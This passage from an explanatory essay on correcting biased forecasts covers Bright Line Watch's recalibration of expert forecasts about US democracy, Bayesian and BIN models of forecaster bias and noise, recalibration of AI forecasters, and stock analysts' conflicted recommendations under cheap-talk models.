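log(p / (1 − p)) = f(median forecast)

where p is the corrected probability. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1. The curve f consists of cubic pieces joined smoothly, so it can bend where the data require it. In practice it seems to bend little. The corrected values that Bright Line Watch has published, which turn 50 percent into 14, 65 into 30, 70 into 41 and 80 into 65, all lie within about 2 points of the simpler logistic rule with two coefficients:

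corrected odds = 0.16 × (stated odds)^1.7

Because the exponent is above 1, the rule also spreads the forecasts out, so a median of 98 percent stays unchanged, while an individual forecast of 98 percent would fall to around 60. One expert may be very confident for idiosyncratic reasons, but a median can only be that high if most experts agree.

There is little evidence for the median curve between 50 and 75 percent. Of the 40 events with a median below 50 percent, one happened, the indictment of Hunter Biden by the end of 2023. Of the 16 with a median above 75 percent, 13 happened. Since 22 percent of all 69 events happened, or 15, only about one of the 13 events in between can have happened. The data therefore look more like a step at 75 percent than a gentle slope, and for medians between 50 and 75 percent the smooth curve gives probabilities higher than the share of those events that happened.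 However, 13 events are too few to show whether the step or the slope is right.

### The gain in accuracy

Little compared the mean squared error of four kinds of forecast.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median forecast | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, which is Little's benchmark. Answering 22 percent every time would score 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17. This benchmark is harder to beat because it requires knowing the overall rate in advance, but it shows how much the bias reduced accuracy. The uncorrected median was no more accurate than this constant, and the typical individual was less accurate. After correction, the median was clearly more accurate than the constant, so the experts knew which events were more likely.

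Most of the gain came from lowering the forecasts rather than from the shape of the curve. Subtracting a flat 23 points would remove the squared bias (0.23², or about 0.05) and reduce the individual error from 0.20 to about 0.15. If the median had the same bias, a flat offset would reduce its error to about 0.12. The curve also avoids negative probabilities, which a flat offset can produce.

The scores overstate the correction's accuracy because Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events and reported no test on other events. Ordinary overfitting is a minor problem, however. If the events were independent and the curve about as flexible as one with four coefficients, the expected error on new events would be about 0.11 instead of 0.10.

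Correlation between the outcomes is a more serious problem. In the survey of October 2024, the experts' average probability was 44 percent, but only 11 percent of the events happened. Donald Trump then won the election and Kamala Harris conceded quickly, which probably prevented several of the feared events at once. Three events did not happen even though the experts' median forecast was 75 percent or more. Two of these were that Trump would attack the counting of mail votes in 2024 and that he would encourage violence during the voting or counting. If he had lost narrowly, the same experts might have looked much less pessimistic.

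Little considers the outcomes almost certainly correlated and therefore gives no confidence interval. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the 69 events provide roughly as much information about the average bias as nine independent ones, and the standard error of the bias rises from about 4 points to about 12. At a correlation of 0.2, they provide roughly as much as five, and the standard error rises to about 16. Even then, the estimated bias of 23 points is well above one standard error, so by the break-even condition a correction should still help on average. But the size of the bias becomes very uncertain and could be, for example, 10 points or 35.

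### Scoring the corrected forecasts

Forecasts made after the curve was fitted are a better test of the correction. Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) reported median probabilities for events that might follow Trump's return to office. The correction lowered the probability that he would create a board to review and remove generals from 70 to 41 percent, and the probability that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 from 50 to 14 percent. Across the nine events whose forecasts Little corrected, the raw medians imply that about six would happen, compared with about four after correction. Some of these forecasts will not be resolved for years, including the one on whether Trump tries to remain in power after January 2029.

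One forecast resolved almost at once. The experts had given a 98 percent chance that the administration would suspend at least one prosecution over the 2020 election or the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, and the correction did not change that figure. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) records that Trump pardoned nearly everyone charged over the attack.

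Another November event shows how hard such forecasts can be to score. The experts gave a 75 percent chance that the administration would direct the Justice Department to investigate Joe Biden or another leading Democrat. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Trump had publicly told the attorney general to prosecute his political enemies, and that the department had subpoenaed five Democratic leaders in Minnesota, including Governor Tim Walz. Whether this fulfills the forecast depends on who counts as a leading Democrat. A stricter Metaculus question, limited to figures such as former presidents and congressional leaders, was still unresolved in August 2026.

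The table omits that event and adds four events with clearer outcomes from later surveys. The value of 15 percent and the two raw values marked "about" come from the curve.

| Event and date of survey | Raw | Corrected | Happened | Raw squared error | Corrected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution suspended (Nov 2024) | 98% | about 98% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Insurrection Act invoked before 2026 (Feb 2025) | 51% | about 15% | No | 0.26 | 0.02 |
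| US citizens sent to El Salvador before July 2025 (Apr 2025) | 50% | 14% | No | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Officials override procedure to pursue a critic of the president (Sept 2025) | about 70% | 41% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Government seeks to revoke citizenship over later conduct (Sept 2025) | about 75% | 53% | Yes | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Average | | | | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Metaculus' *Will President Trump formally invoke the Insurrection Act before 2026?* is the source for the outcome on the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops for law enforcement. The correction made almost no difference overall on these five events. It helped greatly with the two that did not happen but hurt with two that did.

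The comparison also favours the raw forecasts, because an event that happens can be scored immediately, while one that doesn't can be scored only after its deadline. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) gives corrected values that, together with the curve, allow a comparison for seven events due by the end of 2026. Two had happened by August 2026, and for those the raw forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.08, against 0.28 for the corrected ones. Metaculus gave each of the other five, which included a suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court), a probability of a third or less. If none of the five happens, the mean squared error for all seven will be 0.36 for the raw forecasts and 0.22 for the corrected ones. The corrected forecasts would then be much more accurate than the raw ones, though still poor.

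### A different administration

The curve is based on a record that ends before Trump's second term. In 2025, Bright Line Watch described the correction as based on his first term, but the record also includes events from Biden's presidency. Applying the curve to the new administration means assuming that events with a median forecast of 70 percent are as likely to happen under it as they were before.

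The assumption need not hold exactly. Correcting a forecast reduces its expected squared error as long as the true probability is closer to the corrected value than to the raw one. Lowering a forecast from 50 to 14 percent therefore helps if the true probability is below 32 percent, and lowering one from 70 to 41 percent helps if it is below about 56 percent. Only about one in 13 of the past events with median forecasts between 50 and 75 percent happened, so such events would have to become several times more common before the correction did harm on average.

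Some evidence suggests that the bias persisted. In February 2025, Bright Line Watch asked its experts and Metaculus forecasters the same questions, and in April it also used prices from the betting site Polymarket.

| Event | Experts, uncorrected | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of a leading Democrat before 2026 | 67% | 40% |
| Insurrection Act invoked before 2026 | 51% | 20% |
| A chamber of Congress exempts an agency from freedom-of-information law in 2025 | 50% | 15% |
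| Trump adjourns Congress before 2026 | 40% | 8% |
| US citizens sent to El Salvador before July 2025 | 50% | 14% |
| A judge holds the administration in contempt before May 2025 | 60% | 17% |
| Programme of rewards for information leading to deportations before 2027 | 60% | 55% |

In six of the seven cases, the experts' forecasts were 27 to 43 points higher than the platforms', somewhat more than the 23-point bias that Little measured. The correction closed most of these gaps. On the question about rewards, the two groups already agreed, and the correction lowered the experts' forecast to about 25 percent, well below the platforms'. In February, the experts' corrected forecast also gave a lower chance than Metaculus did that the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as FBI director. The Senate confirmed him, but Metaculus forecasters had an advantage because many of them answered later, as his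 confirmation became more likely.

Metaculus forecasters could share a bias, so agreement with them doesn't establish that a forecast is accurate. Metaculus and Mantic, an AI forecasting system, expected the experts to rate US democracy at 50 and 52 out of 100, respectively, at the end of 2025, but the experts rated it at 60. Forecasts based on history can also err in the opposite direction, underestimating a threat when a government breaks with precedent. Mantic, which relied heavily on historical frequencies, gave only an 18 percent chance that the government would try to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship for later conduct. The government did try. The corrected expert forecast had put the chance at 53 percent, and Metaculus had put it at 60 percent.

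The panel has also changed. Bright Line Watch recruited its experts from institutions in a 2016 conference programme until at least February 2025, and from the 2024 programme by September 2025. New members tended to be more pessimistic in Little's data, so an influx of them would make the old curve correct too little.

### Gloomier experts or a weaker democracy

The experts' average rating of US democracy fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. The drop alone doesn't show whether the experts merely became more pessimistic, which would mean their forecasts need a larger correction, or democracy weakened and bad events became more common, which would mean they need a smaller one.

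Political scientists had already debated a similar question. Little and Meng proposed that global democracy ratings may have declined in recent years because the experts who assign them became more pessimistic, rather than because countries became less democratic. Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* notes that Little had published such criticism before leading the group's forecast analysis, which measured its panel's bias.

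The forecasts support part of the argument. Experts overall rated US democracy at 65, while those whose forecasts were neither optimistic nor pessimistic rated it at 70. Pessimism may therefore lower a rating by several points. But steady pessimism would lower every year's rating equally, so pessimism could produce a decline in the ratings only if it grew. Little concedes that the forecasts can't show whether it did, because the surveys asked about different events each time.

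Some evidence also supports the critics. Knutsen and colleagues argued that ratings by specialists in a country should be less biased, and scholars of American politics were the least pessimistic, though their error was still large, at almost 20 points. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues had found that people who answered more surveys were less pessimistic about US democracy, and in Little's data they were also more accurate.

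Between July 2023 and April 2025, the experts' rating of the United States fell from 70 to 53, but their ratings of Great Britain, Mexico and Poland rose by 6 to 9 points. General pessimism would have lowered all four ratings. The experts may still have become too pessimistic about the United States, where most of them live and work.

### The July 2026 forecasts

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) still applies the correction. It compares the corrected expert medians for six events with forecasts from Metaculus and three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The forecasts were close for the least likely events, such as a suspension of habeas corpus in 2027–28, at 4 to 11 percent. For the chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, the corrected expert median was 14 percent and the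 Metaculus forecast was 17 percent, while the AI forecasts ranged from 26 to 42 percent. On the 2024 curve, 14 percent corresponds to a raw median of 50 percent, so the uncorrected expert median would have been the highest forecast instead of the lowest.

Metaculus gave a 45 percent chance that the president or another official would tell federal law enforcement in 2027–28 not to enforce a court order. This was much higher than the experts' corrected forecast of 24 percent and the AI systems' forecasts of 11 to 17 percent.

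The AI systems also found two events that had already happened without Metaculus forecasters noticing. One was a recently retired vice admiral's candidacy for Congress, which the forecasters still put at 7 percent. The other, which they put at 13 percent, was a federal contract worth over $100 million for a company that had donated $1 million to a group linked to Trump. Such oversights can also distort a correction, because forecasters will look more pessimistic than they were if the record of past events wrongly lists some as not having happened.

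The survey also asked for conditional forecasts. The experts gave a 79 percent chance of charges in the first case if the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure in 2027–28. Bright Line Watch suspects that these conditional forecasts are also too pessimistic, but it has no past ones to measure the bias. It therefore multiplied the uncorrected 79 percent by the corrected chance of an announcement, about 49 percent, and got a 39 percent chance of both. If the correction curve for ordinary forecasts also applied to conditional ones, the result would be about 30 percent. The forecasts from Preseen and FutureSearch, 34 and 36 percent, fall between these two estimates.

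## Forecasting tournaments and learned reliability

Bright Line Watch applies one curve to the median forecast of all its experts. Forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and receive scores, produce enough resolved forecasts to estimate several properties of each forecaster at once, including their bias, whether their forecasts are too extreme, how much they know, and how closely their errors match those of other forecasters.

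### Four properties of an expert

Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, combines forecasts of a yes-or-no event through the logarithms of their odds. His model starts from the event's base rate, meaning how often such events happen, and treats each forecast as a reason to move away from it:

combined log odds = L₀ + Σ wᵢ (Lᵢ − bᵢ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the log odds of the base rate, Lᵢ is the log odds of expert i's forecast, bᵢ is the expert's bias and wᵢ is the expert's weight.

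An analyst can estimate these by comparing the average log odds an expert gave to events that happened with the average for events that did not. The bias is the midpoint of the two averages minus L₀. The calibration coefficient κ is the gap between the averages divided by the variance of the expert's log odds around them. If κ is 1, the forecasts need no rescaling. If it is below 1, the expert is overconfident, and the model pulls the forecast towards the base rate. Accuracy is κ times half the gap, and only the ratio between experts' accuracies affects the weights. Dependence, ρ, is the correlation between two experts' log odds among events with the same outcome.

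For two equally accurate experts, each weight is κ/(1 + ρ). Suppose the base rate is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Expert A says 67 percent (2 to 1) and has κ = 1, but tends to double the odds. Expert B says 50 percent (1 to 1) and has no bias, but has κ = ½. Halving A's odds gives 1 to 1, four times the base odds. B's forecast is also four times the base odds, but κ = ½ reduces that factor to its square root, 2. If the experts are independent, the combined odds are ¼ × 4 × 2 = 2, or 67 percent.

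This combined forecast is higher than the corrected forecast from A alone (50 percent) or B alone (33 percent), because independent evidence adds up. It falls to 50 percent with ρ = 0.5 and to 41 percent with ρ = 1. If one expert is much less accurate and the two are highly correlated, the weaker expert's weight can turn negative. At ρ = 0.8, this happens once the stronger expert is about 1.6 times as accurate.

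With a single expert, the formula becomes the logistic rule for correcting odds, with κ as the exponent. The constant that multiplies the odds depends on the base rate as well as the bias. For expert B, it is ½ when the base rate is 20 percent and 1 when it is 50 percent. A rule fitted to one set of questions can therefore fail on another, even if the expert has not changed.

The full model needs a lot of data because ten experts have ten biases, ten calibration coefficients, nine relative accuracies and 45 correlations. Kahn expected users with short records to set some of these by judgement. He also gave a simpler version for N experts who cannot be told apart, in which every weight is κ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). In his simulations with up to ten experts, a rule that assumed independence matched the full model when the experts were independent, but did far worse as the number of experts and their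 correlation grew. Plain averages were less accurate than the full model at low correlations and about as accurate at a correlation of 0.5.

### Separating noise from missing information

A low κ shows that an expert's forecasts vary too much, but not how much of the variation reflects knowledge. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built the BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to separate the variation that reflects knowledge from noise. Their co-authors Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had led the forecasting project that supplied the data.

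They explain the three parts with a fair coin tossed twice, where the forecaster predicts the chance of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25 percent. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0 or 50 percent, and this variation is information because it follows the outcome. One who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also say 0 or 50 percent, but that variation is noise. One who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will say 36 percent before any toss, and the excess over 25 percent is bias. The scatter s² in the simpler offset arithmetic covers both noise in this narrower sense and missing information.

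To apply this to real events, the model assumes that an event happens when the sum of all relevant signals, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of those signals, Z. Both are bell-shaped, and Z* has a variance of 1. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecaster has every relevant signal. Bias, noise and information can be separated only if forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about and corrected for both would produce the same forecasts as an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information.

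The estimates describe the average member of a group, not individuals. In simulations with 100 questions and about 75 forecasters per group, the typical error in each estimate was usually well below 0.05. With only ten questions, the uncertainty ranges were much wider.

### Results from the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of people for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some to training in probability and some to teams that could debate their forecasts. Each year it put the most accurate 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

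Satopää and colleagues analysed forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, using 87 to 191 questions per comparison. They phrased every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19 percent of the time. The table breaks down each improvement in the Brier score by cause.

| Comparison | Reduction in Brier score | Due to noise | Due to information | Due to bias |
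|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 7% | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Training, teams | 12% | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| Teaming, untrained people | 14% | 59% | 14% | 26% |
| Teaming, trained people | 18% | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 33% | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 47% | 50% | 17% | 32% |

Noise reduction was the largest component every time, even for training, which the project had designed to reduce bias. The evidence that noise fell was very strong in all six comparisons, but the evidence that bias fell was strong only in the two teaming comparisons. The model gave a 73 percent probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams, and a 90 percent probability that they were less biased than untrained individuals.

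Superforecasters' forecasts, like analysts' earnings forecasts, started too high and ended slightly too low. In roughly the last ten days, they were more biased than those of regular teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition for rank caused this late bias. Someone who believes an event has a 5 percent chance but reports 0.5 percent will score slightly better if it does not happen, but much worse in the rare case that it does. An offset estimated while the forecasts were still too high would have made the late ones worse by lowering them further.

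### The limits of correcting bias alone

The model's estimates for untrained individuals show how little an offset can achieve. They put the average forecast at 38 percent for events that happened 19 percent of the time. Bias accounts for only part of this 19-point error. Noise alone would have raised the average to 26 percent, because random variation raises low forecasts more than it lowers them when probabilities cannot go below zero.

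The next table puts the same estimates into the model's formula for the expected Brier score. The formula gives 0.242, somewhat higher than the actual score of 0.21, so the differences between rows matter more than the exact values.

| Treatment of the forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.242 |
| Subtract 19 points from each | 0.205 |
| Remove the bias only | 0.194 |
| Replace every forecast with the base rate | 0.152 |
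| Remove the noise only | 0.149 |
| Recalibrate perfectly, including the scale | 0.145 |
| Remove both bias and noise | 0.124 |

Correcting only the bias would reduce these forecasters' error by about a fifth and still leave them less accurate than a constant forecast of 19 percent. Recalibrating the scale of their forecasts as well would double the reduction. Recalibration cannot remove noise, but it limits the resulting error by pulling forecasts towards the base rate, which also discards some real knowledge. Perfectly recalibrated forecasts are equivalent to those of a noise-free forecaster with about a quarter as much information.

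Averaging many forecasters avoids most of that loss because their noise partly cancels out, but someone correcting a single source cannot do this. For a lone forecaster as noisy as these, refitting the scale therefore helps about as much as removing the bias, provided there are enough resolved forecasts to estimate both.

### Which methods of combination reduce which part

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a 2023 follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the BIN model to methods of combining forecasts. Averaging the probabilities that untrained individuals gave 30 days ahead lowered the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by 0.02 because the average was too close to 50 percent and lost some information. Averaging on an unbounded scale similar to log odds largely avoided this and left the bias unchanged.

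Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, reduced noise and bias and added information without needing data on past outcomes. So did a Bayesian method that estimates how much of the disagreement between forecasters is noise.

The follow-up also tested three adjustments that do need past outcomes, alone and in combination. One keeps only the most recent forecasts. Another weights each person's forecasts by reliability, based on their past accuracy and how often they update, and gives people with no record the accuracy of someone who always answers 50 percent. The last recalibrates the average with an intercept and a slope. The researchers fitted the adjustments to all questions but one, predicted that one, and repeated this for every question.

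When all three methods were used together, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias, while the other two contributed about equally to the reduction in noise. Recalibration alone was roughly as accurate as any combination, so reliability weights added little, much as in surveys of economists, where the combination puzzle arises. Recalibration sometimes increased noise at long horizons, probably because it had fitted chance patterns in the data. For superforecasters, a plain average did as well as the more elaborate methods, except shortly before questions resolved.

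### Recalibrating AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, so they build up a forecasting record much faster than people do. Metaculus runs quarterly tournaments for AI systems. Logistic recalibration of their forecasts from two of these tournaments improved the Brier score by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The yes-or-no improvement is equal to the gain from using an offset to remove a constant bias of about 13 percentage points.

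A logistic rule treats every forecast of 80 percent alike. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to read the question together with another model's forecast. It outputs a range of possible probabilities, described by a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. The mean becomes the corrected forecast, and the spread shows how uncertain that correction is. For example, two corrected forecasts can both be 60 percent but have standard deviations of 7 and 20 percentage points.

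Each event happens only once, so outcomes alone are not enough to determine which spread is right. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator on human forecasts. They used the spread of opinion among forecasters for Metaculus questions, but for Polymarket questions they had only price movements over time, a less direct measure of disagreement.

They fitted the calibrator to 7,824 questions, used 1,917 more to choose its settings, and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. An ordinary logistic fit with two coefficients reduced the score to 0.129, which is about four fifths of the calibrator's improvement. Without the human forecasts, the calibrator's score rose only to 0.128.

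The calibrator had a clearer advantage on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that had supplied no training data. The logistic fit raised the Brier score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.228. The logistic fit may have failed because the Kalshi questions had a different base rate, which would make its constant wrong. The Kalshi questions were also harder, and Qwen3-32B's forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent for only 60 percent of them, compared with 80 percent of the original test questions.

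### Pairing two models

Since recalibration cannot remove noise, combining a model with a second one may help more than correcting it alone. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 70 AI models on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts as real events resolve. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common, and asked whether two weaker models could match the strongest one in the group. The combined forecast was

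w₁ × first forecast + w₂ × second forecast

with weights fitted on half the questions and tested on the other half.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. This overstates what a user could expect, because the researchers picked the best pair in each group by its results on the test questions, from an average of about 70 pairs. Across all 1,121 pairs, 28 percent matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6 percent when the two forecasts had equal weights. The random split could also put closely related questions in both halves, which would make the fitted weights look better than they are.

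In one group, the weights were 0.42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.25 for GPT-4.1. Because these add up to less than one, the formula lowers every forecast on which the models agree. If both models forecast 60 percent, the combined forecast would be about 40 percent. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting an upward bias, not only from combining the models.

To check this, Peng and colleagues also recalibrated each weaker model separately with a logistic fit. They report that recalibration alone cannot generally explain the gains from pairing, which is consistent with the BIN results, where noise mattered more than bias. But they left the strongest model in each group uncorrected, so the 28 percent does not measure how often a pair would beat a strong model after recalibration.

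### Recalibration that changes over time

All these corrections stay fixed once fitted. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, point out that a fixed correction removes the average fault over the whole record, so it is wrong whenever the current fault differs from that average. Croushore's inflation forecasts are an extreme case, because periods of opposite bias cancelled out.

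Their method applies to forecasts that assign probabilities to a full range of outcomes. After each outcome, it records the probability that the forecast gave to a result at or below the actual one. If a forecast put a 90 percent chance on inflation of 4 percent or less and inflation was exactly 4 percent, the recorded value is 0.9. For a well-calibrated source, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0, the forecasts have been too high.

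The method runs five versions of the correction in parallel. One never changes the forecast, and the others adjust to new outcomes at speeds from very slow to rapid. The faster ones combine a lasting adjustment with a temporary one that fades. Each version's weight in the final correction depends on its recent accuracy, with evidence losing half its influence after about 14 periods. If correction has not been helping, most of the weight can move to the version that leaves the forecast unchanged.

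Another variant uses a neural network to predict faults from the shape of the current forecast, before the outcome is known. It gave the largest gains in simulations where the fault alternated between forms.

Wu and Griffin tested the methods on forecasts of nine exchange rates and of US inflation. Calibration generally improved, but accuracy improved mainly where the original forecasts were poorly calibrated. They explain this mathematically by showing that the largest possible gain depends on how miscalibrated the source is, and that a badly chosen correction can make a nearly calibrated forecast worse.

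They did not test AI forecasters, whose faults may change more abruptly than those of an inflation survey. The ForecastBench data that Peng and colleagues used contain 313 model configurations from 30 rounds of forecasting in less than two years. A correction that adapts quickly still has to wait for outcomes. When questions take a year to resolve, a newer model may have replaced the old one before the first errors are known.

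## Stock recommendations from analysts who expect to be discounted

An analyst who expects investors to discount a recommendation may exaggerate it to compensate, in which case the correction itself changes the bias. Even corrections that adapt over time assume that this doesn't happen. Besides forecasting earnings, stock analysts advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. They have a motive to exaggerate because many work for banks that also underwrite share issues, which means selling a company's new shares to investors for a fee. Companies tend to expect favourable coverage from their underwriters, so a bank can lose business if its analyst gives an honest "sell" recommendation.

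### Which investors discount the advice

*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) tested whether investors allow for this conflict. The sample contained 121,130 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 on companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. In about 9 percent of cases the analyst was "affiliated", meaning the analyst's bank had recently underwritten the company's shares or bonds, or soon would. On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), unaffiliated analysts' recommendations averaged 3.76, and affiliated analysts' averaged about a quarter of a point higher. Fewer than 5 percent of all recommendations were to sell.

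The researchers treated trades below $20,000 as those of individuals and trades above $50,000 as those of institutions, and left out the sizes in between. They classed a trade as buyer-initiated if its price was closer to the sellers' asking price than to the buyers' bid, a sign that the buyer wanted to trade at once. For each group they then calculated

trade imbalance = (buyer-initiated − seller-initiated) / (buyer-initiated + seller-initiated)

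over the two trading days from the recommendation, and compared it with the group's usual imbalance in the same shares that year.

| Recommendation | Large traders, unaffiliated analyst | Large traders, affiliated analyst | Small traders, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | No extra buying | Buy |
| Buy | No reaction | Weaker than for unaffiliated | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | Sell | No reaction |
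| Sell | Sell | Sell | Sell |

Small traders took the ratings literally, while large traders behaved as if they had subtracted one step, reading "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell". Large traders lowered positive ratings from affiliated analysts further.

Even if some small traders did not know which analysts were affiliated, that would not explain why they ignored the general shortage of sell ratings, which anyone could see. They also showed no abnormal reaction to analysts whose firms never underwrote anything, although those analysts were the least biased and easy to identify.

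A portfolio that followed every affiliated recommendation literally trailed the market by 17.8 percent over a year, while one that followed unaffiliated recommendations trailed it by 4.5 percent. Much of the gap probably reflects the poor performance of companies that had just issued shares. Among those companies alone, the affiliated portfolio returned 11.5 percent and the unaffiliated one 13.8 percent, while buying all of them returned 15.8 percent.

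Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, concluded from share prices and trading volumes that the market as a whole discounts conflicted analysts correctly, even during the bubble of the late 1990s. This is only partly compatible with Malmendier and Shanthikumar's finding that small trades around recommendations earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year less than large ones. If large traders set prices that reflect the conflict, small traders would lose little by ignoring it.

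### How the ratings changed after 2002

In May 2002, US regulators approved new rules for analysts. According to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the rules stopped investment bankers from supervising analysts and required research reports to disclose conflicts of interest. Each report also had to show what share of the firm's ratings were buys, holds and sells. In April 2003, ten large firms agreed to go further in a settlement with the authorities, by physically separating research from investment banking and no longer tying analysts' pay to banking revenue. Two more firms settled in 2004, and the payments exceeded $1.4 billion.

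*Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) tracked the ratings of 463 banks and brokerage firms through this period. The figures below come from a University of Michigan summary of that work, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). The share of holds is what remains after subtracting buys and sells.

| Date | Buy | Hold | Sell |
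|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% |

The share of buy recommendations fell by 32 percentage points. Of that drop, 14 points came before mid-2002, while stock prices were falling, and 15 came in the six months when the disclosure rule took effect. Barber and colleagues attribute the drop to both the rule and the weaker economy.

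Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that buys became more informative as they became rarer, but that holds, sells and recommendations overall became less informative. Sells became less informative even though a "sell" that analysts give to one stock in six could in principle be more useful to investors than a "buy" that they give to three in four. Many firms had replaced five-step rating scales with three-step ones. Of the four studies of informativeness that GAO reviewed, three found that rating changes were no more informative than before, or were less so, and one found that the market reacted more strongly to them.

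On a three-step scale, the old one-step offset turns every "buy" into a "hold", so an investor who kept using it would never buy anything. The extra discount for affiliation was also out of date. Kadan and colleagues found that affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue buy ratings, although they were still reluctant to issue negative ones.

The change was especially large at the banks that settled. Madureira (2004) found that the first ten banks to settle downgraded stocks aggressively and began to issue negative ratings much more often than other large brokerage firms did. GAO also cites a study by Guan, Lu and Wong, which found that the settling banks' analysts rated the same stocks lower than other analysts did. By then, applying an extra discount to the settling banks' ratings would have been a correction in the wrong direction.

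### Why a listener cannot just subtract the bias

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of advice from a biased expert. In a simple version, an analyst knows a stock's true value x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The investor wants to act on x, but the analyst wants the investor to act on x + 0.1. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer. The investor knows about the bias, and the analyst faces no penalty for exaggerating.

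If the investor subtracts 0.1 from every report, the analyst reports x + 0.2. If the investor then subtracts 0.2, the analyst reports x + 0.3, and so on, so precise reports never acquire a stable meaning.

Vague ones can. Let "low" mean that the value is between 0 and some boundary a, and "high" that it is between a and 1. The investor acts on the middle of the range, which is a/2 after "low" and (1 + a)/2 after "high". An analyst who sees a value exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two words, or analysts just to one side of it would use the wrong one. The action this analyst prefers, a + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the investor's two actions:

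a + 0.1 = (1 + 2a)/4

so a = 0.3. The investor acts on 0.15 or 0.65. An analyst who sees a value of 0.25 would like the investor to act on 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so willingly says "low".

A third message is not possible. The same condition applies at every boundary, so each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. Three messages would fit if the bias were halved to 0.05, but at 0.25 even two do not fit and the investor learns nothing.

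The investor's actions in this model are correct on average, so there is no directional bias left to subtract, but the conflict of interest makes them less precise. Their mean squared error is 0.031 with two messages, compared with 0.083 with no information and zero with an honest analyst.

The model does not explain why firms moved to three-step rating scales after 2002. The rules were meant to weaken the bias, and in the model a weaker bias allows more messages. The model also leaves out small traders who take recommendations at face value.

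### When exaggeration is costly or some investors are credulous

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) showed that inflated claims can still convey precise information if exaggeration has a downside for the speaker or if some listeners are credulous.

Suppose first that an analyst who exaggerates by e pays a cost of k × e², perhaps through fines, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. Raising the report by a further small amount d raises the investor's estimate by d, which is worth about 2bd to an analyst with bias b. It also adds about 2ked to the cost. The gain and the cost balance when

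exaggeration = b/k

With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the analyst reports x + 0.2. An investor who knows this subtracts 0.2 and recovers x exactly. If values have a lower limit, the exaggeration is smaller near that limit and approaches b/k as values increase.

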